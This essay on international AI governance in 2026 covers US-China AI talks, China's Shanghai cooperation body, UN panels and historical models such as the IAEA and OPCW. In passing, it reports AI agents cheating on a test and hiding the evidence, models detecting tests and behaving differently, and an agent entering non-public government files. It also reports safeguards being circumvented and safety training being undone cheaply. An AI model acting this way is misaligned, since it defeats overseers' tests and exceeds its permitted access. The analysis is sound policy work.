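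The convention's members showed that they could act early in 1995, when they banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had made much use of them. But few generals needed them, whereas autonomous drones are becoming important in Ukraine and elsewhere. The members have not banned or restricted any other kind of weapon since the 1990s.

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate outside the current forum, which requires consensus. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on these weapons. Governments frustrated by the same consensus rule had earlier left the forum to write a treaty banning cluster bombs. They adopted it in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. The founders of a global AI agency would also have to choose between a voting rule that gives every great power a veto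 and a treaty that the great powers may ignore.

### What the United States accepts and rejects

At the summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said AI was almost entirely positive but had some dangers that called for care. He said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

His government objects much less to control that it exercises itself. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that someone had got around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone for 18 days, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* recounts. No existing international body could have given such an order,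 and neither could the institution in the Finnish-Norwegian Call. Foreign governments had no say in the decision, although it cut off their citizens too.

Trump has been more lenient with companies on general safety rules. On 29 September he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court could enforce it. The Brussels Times described it as mainly self-regulation. The outside auditors could still help an international agency, which could ask to see their findings and use them as a starting point for its own inspections.

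### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in May 2024, in Geneva, but published no results. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Under Trump, the United States and China moved their discussion of AI into the trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led a first dialogue there in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold another dialogue in November (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). Trump said that the United States was at least a year ahead and was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

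A channel could be valuable even between rivals who agree on nothing else. If AI agents in an American test broke into a Chinese power company, China might take it for a deliberate attack, and the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that neither government has an established way to reassure the other. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes his argument and a warning from Stephen Wu, an investor, that much depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

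Chinese commentators want to settle similar details. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, lists what needs settling, including which events each side would have to report, how quickly, what information it would share and what would happen if it did not. It also calls for a common definition of a serious risk. Neither China nor the United States would have to admit inspectors, so the proposal avoids the trade-off between transparency and security that defeated the Baruch Plan. The weakness is that each government must first learn of an incident from its own companies, and OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents in July.

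Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, his government tightened the limits on remote access to advanced American chips, and China protested.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act by itself in major military operations. A Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, but does not mention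 a military agreement. Within two days, American diplomats in Geneva declined to commit to a binding treaty on much the same subject.

KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump, back in Washington, announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November as the date of their next official dialogue, but it is unclear whether it took place. The leaders had exchanged views on AI that month, but there is still no agreed definition of an incident.

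Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, told The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. This seems right, but it is no reason to dismiss the channel, since the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before their first treaty limiting nuclear arms.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

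China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn as a way to set rules and make AI a "public good", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. The signatories included China, Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)), but not the United States.

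KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports on what it calls the world's first intergovernmental organisation for AI. That description is fair if it means an organisation with its own founding agreement, which the Global Partnership on AI never had. Xinhua reports that the new organisation aims to promote cooperation and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The reported aims do not include inspecting developers or making binding rules, so it does not look like a global AI agency.

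China's organisation went from proposal to signature in only a year, probably because members gave up so little. Guterres attended the signing and said that every country needed a seat at the table. Developing countries might reasonably join both this organisation and any later UN body. The danger is that China could use its organisation as a reason to refuse outside rules, while the United States cites Chinese influence as a reason to reject international bodies altogether.

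### The UN track

When the General Assembly created its scientific panel, it also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where governments discuss the panel's findings and their own policies. The first was in Geneva in July 2026, and the next will be in New York in May 2027. Each ends with a summary by its chairs, which no government has to sign. Both the Dialogue and the panel are limited to non-military AI.

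Dwan, who worked on the 2024 compact that led to both bodies, recalls that some developing countries were suspicious of the word "safety". They asked whether rich countries wanted another treaty like the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep a powerful technology from them. She now sees more agreement that governments need to manage the risks. Developing countries also take a larger part in technical work than before. At a June meeting of the ITU group that writes security standards, 29 of the 42 national delegations came from countries that borrow from the World Bank. Biometric Update reports that the group's projects on AI agents have grown from 8 to 25 in a year and include ways to identify an agent, record what it does and suspend it.

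The most specific treaty proposal came from Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, who suggested a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards on 26 September. He pointed to two separate bodies, the ITU for technical standards and the IAEA for verification. He wanted to begin with comparable tests and cross-border incident reports because countries do not trust each other enough for more. The Vienna Convention on ozone also began with research and cooperation, and the Montreal Protocol added limits two years later. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration asking the General Assembly to start negotiations.

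In his appeal in Barbados that month, Guterres also called for action on autonomous weapons. He allowed a year for a framework on AI risks. That is very short by the UN's own record, since its scientific panel issued its first report 21 months after members promised to create the panel. Governments might agree within a year on common forms for reporting incidents, but agreeing on an overseer with the right to examine models would almost certainly take longer.

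The General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December 2026. Such meetings do not adopt resolutions, and this one is meant to build support for the Dialogue in May. Supporters of Singapore's convention could use it to find out how many governments would vote to open negotiations. They should also find out how many of those would let a convention apply to companies before a model's release, because all the 2026 incidents that Biometric Update lists happened at that stage.

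### Which jobs already have somebody doing them

| Job | Who does it now | What nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | UN panel; International AI Safety Report | Examine company records by right |
| Set standards | ITU; OECD; the institutes' network, for test methods | Set common capability thresholds |
| Verify | National institutes, mostly by consent; the EU, for models on its market | Inspect developers worldwide |
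| Run joint research | The institutes, through joint tests | Run a shared safety laboratory |
| Restrict or enforce | National governments; the EU | Enforce limits worldwide |
| Respond to emergencies | The United States and China, once their channel works | Warn and advise other countries |

The European Union is the closest thing to an international authority over AI companies. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and impose fines. The EU's 27 member states could agree to these powers because they already share a parliament, a court and a market. Companies outside the EU have to comply only if they offer their models there.

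No body audits national AI authorities the way ICAO audits aviation regulators. An agency that assessed whether the American or Chinese government supervises its AI developers competently would not duplicate existing work.

Another gap is emergency warnings. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had got into non-public files on a government portal for health statistics. A review found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data. Australia belongs to the institutes' network and signed the Call, but neither requires the United States or OpenAI to warn Australia if a similar incident occurs.

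## Where AI differs from the earlier cases

Governments founded the IAEA 12 years after Hiroshima, and no other body with inspectors was founded sooner after its technology was first used. The waits in the table start at first use, or at the first clear warning if the danger was a side effect or a crime.

| Body | Wait for a working body | Who held the technology | What outsiders could observe | Strongest power |
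|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan's authority | Never founded | US government | Mines, ore, large plants | None (planned: ownership of mines and plants) |
| IAEA | 12 years: Hiroshima, 1945, to 1957 | Governments, later also power companies | Uranium and plutonium, down to single particles | Inspect plants and report states to the Security Council |
| OPCW | 82 years: gas at Ypres, 1915, to 1997 | Armies and chemical companies | Factories, records, samples | Inspect any site in a member state at short notice |
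| Biological Weapons Convention | No inspectorate 101 years after the 1925 ban on use | Governments, universities, drug companies | Very little | None |
| ICAO | 44 years: first powered flight, 1903, to 1947 | Airlines, manufacturers, air forces | Aircraft, crashes, regulators' records | Set standards, with an opt-out, and audit regulators |
| FATF | 19 years: first American law against laundering, 1970, to 1989 | Banks | Laws, court results, bank records | Put a country on a public list |
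| Montreal Protocol | 15 years: CFC hypothesis, 1974, to 1989 | A few chemical companies | Gases in the air | Tighten limits by a vote that binds the losers |
| IPCC | 9 years: American academy's warning, 1979, to 1988 | Companies and states that burn fossil fuels | Air, temperature, ice | Approve scientific findings |
| CERN | 22 years: first atom split with an accelerator, 1932, to 1954 | Universities and governments | Nearly everything, because physicists publish | Own and run the machines |
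| UN panel on AI | 4 years: ChatGPT, 2022, to 2026 | A few AI companies | Large data centres, released models, company disclosures | Publish findings without government approval |

The start dates are partly a matter of choice. The OPCW took only about 14 years to set up, counting from Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s, and a count for AI could start in the 1950s, when research was already under way.

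Most of these bodies got their strongest powers long after they were founded, so their founding dates also make them look faster than they were. The FATF published its first list of uncooperative countries 11 years after it began. The OPCW gained the power to name attackers after 21 years, the IAEA got the Additional Protocol after 40, and ICAO began compulsory audits after 52. The Montreal Protocol is the exception. Its members voted to phase out CFCs completely less than three years after signing. If an AI agency opened in 2028 and developed at the FATF's pace, it would first penalise a country in 2039.

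### Private owners and many uses

A difference between AI and an earlier technology is a problem only if the earlier body depended on something AI lacks. By that test, private ownership of AI is the smallest obstacle. The OPCW inspects private factories, and the Montreal Protocol took private companies' products off the market. Both were possible because governments passed laws that bound their own companies, and governments could do the same for AI developers.

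Regulators would still be badly outmatched by AI companies. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the policy institute Chatham House, notes that Britain gave its AI institute £100 million for its first two years. One very large training run can cost several times that. The American aviation regulator's reliance on Boeing's own staff to certify the 737 MAX is a worrying parallel.

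Many earlier bodies also dealt with technologies that had several uses, and they could cope as long as inspectors could tell what was allowed from what was not. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, the Soviet Union had to scrap its SS-20 missiles but could keep building the SS-25, whose first stage looked much the same from outside. American inspectors therefore monitored the factory gate and could X-ray the containers that came out. Hickey, as reported in Hatz's review of research on the nuclear analogy, draws the lesson from this treaty that permitted and forbidden AI systems should be easy to tell apart. Nobody yet has a comparable instrument for AI models, so the precedent fits AI only partly.

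### Copying and speed

Soviet spies copied the design of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union still needed reactors and plutonium, and took four years to build a bomb. Someone who copies a trained AI model has the finished product within hours.

Encryption software is a closer match to AI. It is the best precedent for controlling software that anyone can copy, and American export controls on it failed. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages. American law treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes, but copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of the controls.

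AI models pose a further risk because users can alter their copies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than 20 cents. Gomes argues that restricting downloads would push users towards unsupervised suppliers, and that control should move to the hardware. Future chips could prove what they were running, and a body with a role similar to the IAEA's could oversee the system. This might work for large models that need new chips, but it would do little about smaller models that already run on ordinary computers.

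Gomes also reports that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. ICAO takes about that long to adopt one standard. Some earlier bodies could write rules much faster, as the FATF did after 11 September. But no earlier inspectors had to keep up with a technology changing this fast, and treaties with inspectors have had trouble even with much slower changes. Wasil and colleagues give the example of New START, a nuclear arms treaty that struggled to deal with hypersonic weapons.

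### Two rivals and many opinions

The treaties on strategic nuclear weapons are a strong precedent for agreement between two rival leading states. START I, in force from 1994, let American and Russian inspectors stay around the clock at certain missile facilities in each other's country. They could check every vehicle or container large enough to hold a restricted item. Russia stopped inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Rivals can accept very intrusive inspections, but those inspections may end if relations worsen.

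Rival states agreed to much less on software than in the earlier cases. According to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a UN group on cyber security first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms, including one against attacking critical infrastructure. The next round of talks broke down, and Russia and the United States then sponsored separate groups. In 2021 both groups reaffirmed the norms, which are still not binding.

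The United States and China may find an agreement on AI most practical when the race between them is most dangerous. In a study that Hatz reviews, Stafford and colleagues modelled technology races and found that those between closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. But the Baruch Plan suggests that rivals of equal strength can trade disclosures more easily than a leader and a follower can.

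Some governments worry most about losing control of AI, others about jobs or about being left without it. Governments also disagreed about the danger when they signed the Montreal Protocol, before anyone had firmly explained the ozone hole, but they agreed on what the harm would be. *The Internet Had a North Star* (Komaitis, 2026) contrasts AI with the internet, where governments that fought bitterly over censorship still shared the aim of connecting every network. Komaitis saw no such common aim at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI in July.

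The Chicago conference of 1944 is a partial match for AI. The United States and Britain disagreed about what an aviation body was for, but they still founded one to do the technical work. The arrangement worked because each country gained when more countries' aircraft could land safely. Common test methods for AI would be useful in the same way, but limits on the strongest models would require the leading countries to give something up.

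### Systems that act against instructions

Technology has escaped its operators' control before. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet weapons plant. In 1988, a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to spread quietly across the internet, but it copied itself faster than he expected and disabled thousands of computers. On the 737 MAX, software kept pushing the plane's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

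These are weak matches, because Morris's program and Boeing's software did what their authors had written, and anthrax has no aims. By contrast, the UN's scientific panel concluded that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack had set out to cheat on a test and hide the evidence. Inspectors in Iraq and Syria were used to people who concealed things, but the uranium and the sarin behaved the same whether or not an inspector was present. Some AI models, unlike anything earlier agencies had to inspect, can detect a test and may change their behaviour during it.

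The possibility that a model could deceive its testers may make cooperation easier as well as harder. Saddam Hussein knew what he was hiding from weapons inspectors, whereas a company whose model deceives its testers is being deceived too. The United States and China would both benefit from a reliable way to test whether a model is hiding something, and either could use it without revealing a model to the other. A company might still avoid testing thoroughly if a bad result would delay a profitable release.

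### All seven features together

Each earlier body faced only some of the difficulties that AI poses together, which is partly why it could manage them. START inspectors counted government-owned missiles that changed slowly. The OPCW could enter private factories because the great powers had decided to give up the chemical weapons those factories might make. Members of the Montreal Protocol could let a majority tighten the limits because no country expected refrigerants to give it a military advantage.

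The methods also conflict with each other. A fast-moving technology calls for majority votes, but rival powers usually insist on consensus. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, decides everything by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has obstructed updates to the control lists, that other members have had to impose controls outside the group, and that the group has no procedure for expelling members. A list of dangerous AI capabilities managed under the same rules could be out of date within months. Protecting trade secrets also takes time. An inspected state can negotiate for days over what chemical inspectors may see, but an AI incident might be over in hours.

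If an agency had an 80% chance of coping with each of the seven features, and those chances were independent, it would have only a 21% chance of coping with all of them. In practice the chances are not independent, because access to the largest data centres before a model's release would help with copying, speed and disobedient systems at once. An agency with a narrow job would also not have to cope with all seven. One that collected incident reports, for instance, could work without knowing how to test for deception.

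Several bodies could divide the work. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) propose strengthening the existing "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in overall charge. This would let China join one body and the United States another, and a failure in one would not bring down the rest. The drawback, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, is that sharing responsibility among everyone leaves nobody responsible. That matters little for scientific reports or test methods, but a great deal when AI agents from one country are inside another country's computers and somebody has to respond.

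### Lessons from five security agreements

Wasil and colleagues compared the IAEA, the START treaties, the OPCW, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Biological Weapons Convention to find lessons for AI. Their main lesson, based on the Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, is that an agreement needs verification. This is convincing for anything a state would gain by secretly keeping. It applies less to common standards, which governments often follow because it suits them.

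Successful international bodies give extra weight to countries with the technology they oversee. The IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its Board for countries advanced in nuclear technology, and the OPCW's council sets aside seats for the leading chemical producers in each region. An AI agency could guarantee seats to the United States and China and elect the rest by region. Neither country would have a veto, however, and they might well refuse to join on those terms.

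Another lesson is that countries will probably accept more openness if they think AI is more dangerous. Disagreement about the danger would then limit inspections as well as rules.

Wasil and colleagues expect an agency to need strong technical staff, who may not want a job that is only policing. The American consultants of 1946 thought the same. An agency that also did research or helped countries use AI would appeal to them more, and sharing the benefits would give governments a reason to join.

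The earlier cases give little reassurance about enforcement. An AI agency that relied on the Security Council, as the IAEA and the OPCW do, could not punish the United States or China, because each can veto sanctions. The most likely alternative is trade measures outside the Council, but these are weaker against large economies.

### Does agreement need a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues see another way past the two powers. They argue that binding rules on AI are close to impossible under present conditions, and that rapid progress may come only when a disaster makes inaction too costly. They think a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if

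- the harm is undeniable;
- it hits all the major powers about equally;
- it falls in a field with trusted experts;
- institutions already exist to deal with it.

The strongest of the earlier cases is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks failed across the major economies, and governments understood how the losses spread. They turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, and agreed on stricter rules for how much capital banks must hold.

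The other two cases turned out differently. In May 2017 the WannaCry program locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, including many in British hospitals. Britain reorganised its response to cyber attacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had the job. Covid-19 killed at least seven million people by official counts and probably several times that. Governments argued over its origin and competed for vaccines, and the agreement they eventually adopted contains few firm obligations to share them.

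Nuclear accidents support the conditions quite well. Radiation from Chernobyl crossed Europe in 1986, and within five months governments had adopted two treaties through the IAEA, one on early warning and one on assistance. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania released little radiation, caused no radiation problem for other countries, and led to no treaty. But the 2011 Fukushima accident, which had the same severity rating as Chernobyl, produced only a non-binding plan, perhaps because the main treaties already existed.

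Wilkinson and colleagues studied only crises, however, so their cases cannot show that agreement fails without one. Governments founded CERN without a disaster in physics and ICAO without one in civil aviation, though the Second World War had made them readier to build institutions. They also banned blinding lasers before any disaster. Terrible events don't always produce agreement either. In 1946, the year after Hiroshima was bombed, governments failed to agree on international control of atomic energy.

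Across these cases, a crisis seems to do more to expand existing bodies than to create new ones. The FATF already had members and rules when it added terrorist financing to its remit in seven weeks. The International Energy Agency is a partial exception. Governments created it about a year after the 1973 oil embargo, but its founders were mostly allied oil importers that the embargo had hurt in similar ways.

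The attack on Hugging Face came four months after Wilkinson and colleagues published their paper. Investigators could clearly identify who was responsible, but the direct damage fell mainly on one company, and no international body had a mandate to respond. The response was about as modest as one would expect from the four conditions. About 20 countries asked for safeguards, and Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a communication channel. Britain said it would consider a law requiring companies to report serious incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), which called the countries' statement "just a call to action". In December, Krasodomski still thought that global guardrails would need the United States and China (*How the UK should push for safer AI*, 2026).

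Wilkinson and colleagues advise governments to draft agreements in advance, in parts that can be adapted to whatever happens. This is good advice even if a crisis turns out to be unnecessary for reaching agreement. The United States had a draft of the ozone treaty's Kigali Amendment ready years before other countries were willing to adopt it. Poorer countries have a particular reason to take part early, because they had little say in the financial rules written after 2008 and had to live with them. Waiting for a disaster would be much worse, because an AI crisis that China blamed on an American company, or the United States on a Chinese one, could easily end cooperation.

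### The proposals nobody remembers

Al Ramiah and colleagues call the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes the strongest precedents for binding AI rules with inspections. These regimes show that international inspection is possible, but people cite them because they exist, and citing only them leaves out the attempts that failed. Governments also discussed routine international inspections under the Baruch Plan and the biological weapons protocol of 2001, and neither proposal was adopted. Two of these four attempts succeeded, and even that overstates the success rate, because it excludes ideas that never reached negotiations.

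The comparison by Wasil and colleagues has the same limitation. All five agreements it covers took effect, so it can show why a treaty works badly but provides little evidence about why governments refuse to sign one.

In 1948 more than 50 countries signed a charter for an International Trade Organization, but the US Congress never approved it and the organisation never opened. Governments instead relied on a provisional tariff agreement for 47 years, until they founded the World Trade Organization in 1995. Supporters of an AI agency might likewise fail to establish it but still get a provisional agreement that remains useful for decades.

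A difference between AI and an earlier case matters if the earlier body's success depended on the feature AI lacks. The IAEA depended on material that inspectors could count, and chips are a partial substitute for that. Sceptics are wrong to dismiss the earlier cases just because none matches AI exactly, since the same objection would have ruled out each earlier body before it existed. In 1956 no permanent agency had ever sent inspectors into the power plants of countries at peace to measure what was inside. In 1986 no treaty had made the world's chemical companies give up a whole family of products.

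Nobody can establish from history how much any single feature mattered. Ord, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, points out that nobody can rerun events with one thing changed. Hatz adds that AI may change faster than scholars can study it, so the most useful comparison may change too. Early studies mostly covered the 1940s, when few people knew what nuclear technology would lead to, and later ones mostly covered the treaties and inspections that followed.

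### The sovereignty objection

The most powerful opponent of a global AI agency is the United States government. Axios (2025) quoted the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, telling a UN debate, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". In New Delhi the following February, he argued that AI "cannot lead to a brighter future if it is subject to bureaucracies" and that rules should fit each country's own needs and interests, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* notes that President Trump has called global governance a form of "coercion and dominance". Some commentary, such as Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, welcomed the message that the UN would not dictate American policy.

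These statements have a serious argument behind them. American voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly, but not the board of an international agency. Most of the agency's members would have no frontier companies, so they would lose little from strict rules. If the rules were slow or foolish, the leading country would bear the consequences.

This is a strong case against a single authority that licenses or owns models. The case is much weaker against bodies like ICAO, whose founding treaty begins by recognising each state's complete sovereignty over its airspace, or the FATF, which leaves bank supervision to national authorities. The United States has also accepted foreign inspectors in private American chemical plants since the 1990s, after its Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention. It gave up some control in return for the right to have other countries inspected.

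AI made in America already affects other countries' sovereignty. Australian voters, for example, had no say over how OpenAI tested the agent that got into their government's files. In New Delhi, Kratsios urged countries to build "sovereign" AI on American technology, but a country that depends on that technology has less control than the word implies. Four months later, Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models.

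None of these replies obliges the United States to join or stay. It left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and IPS Journal notes that Trump withdrew from the OECD's 2021 agreement on a minimum corporate tax as soon as he returned to office. Wilkinson and colleagues say China cannot accept outsiders' access to confidential model weights and training. Any agency founded in the next few years would need some useful work it could do without full cooperation from either country.

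### The objection that nobody could check

Security researcher Muhammad Amir, in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (Australian Institute of International Affairs), accepts nuclear arms control as a model for writing AI rules but not for enforcing them. He argues that inspectors can visit a building full of centrifuges, but data, algorithms, computing power and talent are spread across the world economy. In his view, Washington would not accept a freeze unless it could confirm that Beijing was observing it, and Beijing would not stop while American companies were ahead.

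Inspectors could not reliably verify a freeze on all frontier research, because much of that research leaves no trace they could find. Large training runs are easier to check. Baker, in a study that Hatz reviews, argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments developed the methods in advance. Verification only has to catch a violation that is big enough to matter, early enough for the other side to respond. Better algorithms will make that harder each year, so Baker's condition about developing the methods in advance is demanding.

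Amir would begin with restraints that he thinks benefit any country that observes them, whatever its rivals do. One is a rule that a human must authorise any lethal force, because an army whose machines can escalate on their own endangers itself first. This seems too optimistic, because a commander who believes the enemy's drones react faster without a human has a reason to remove the human from his own. In November 2026 the United States and Russia both declined to commit to a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

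His other proposal, crisis communication between the major powers, fits his argument much better. A government that truthfully warns its rival about an escaped AI system gives away some information, but it lowers the chance of retaliation even if it cannot verify anything about the rival's models.
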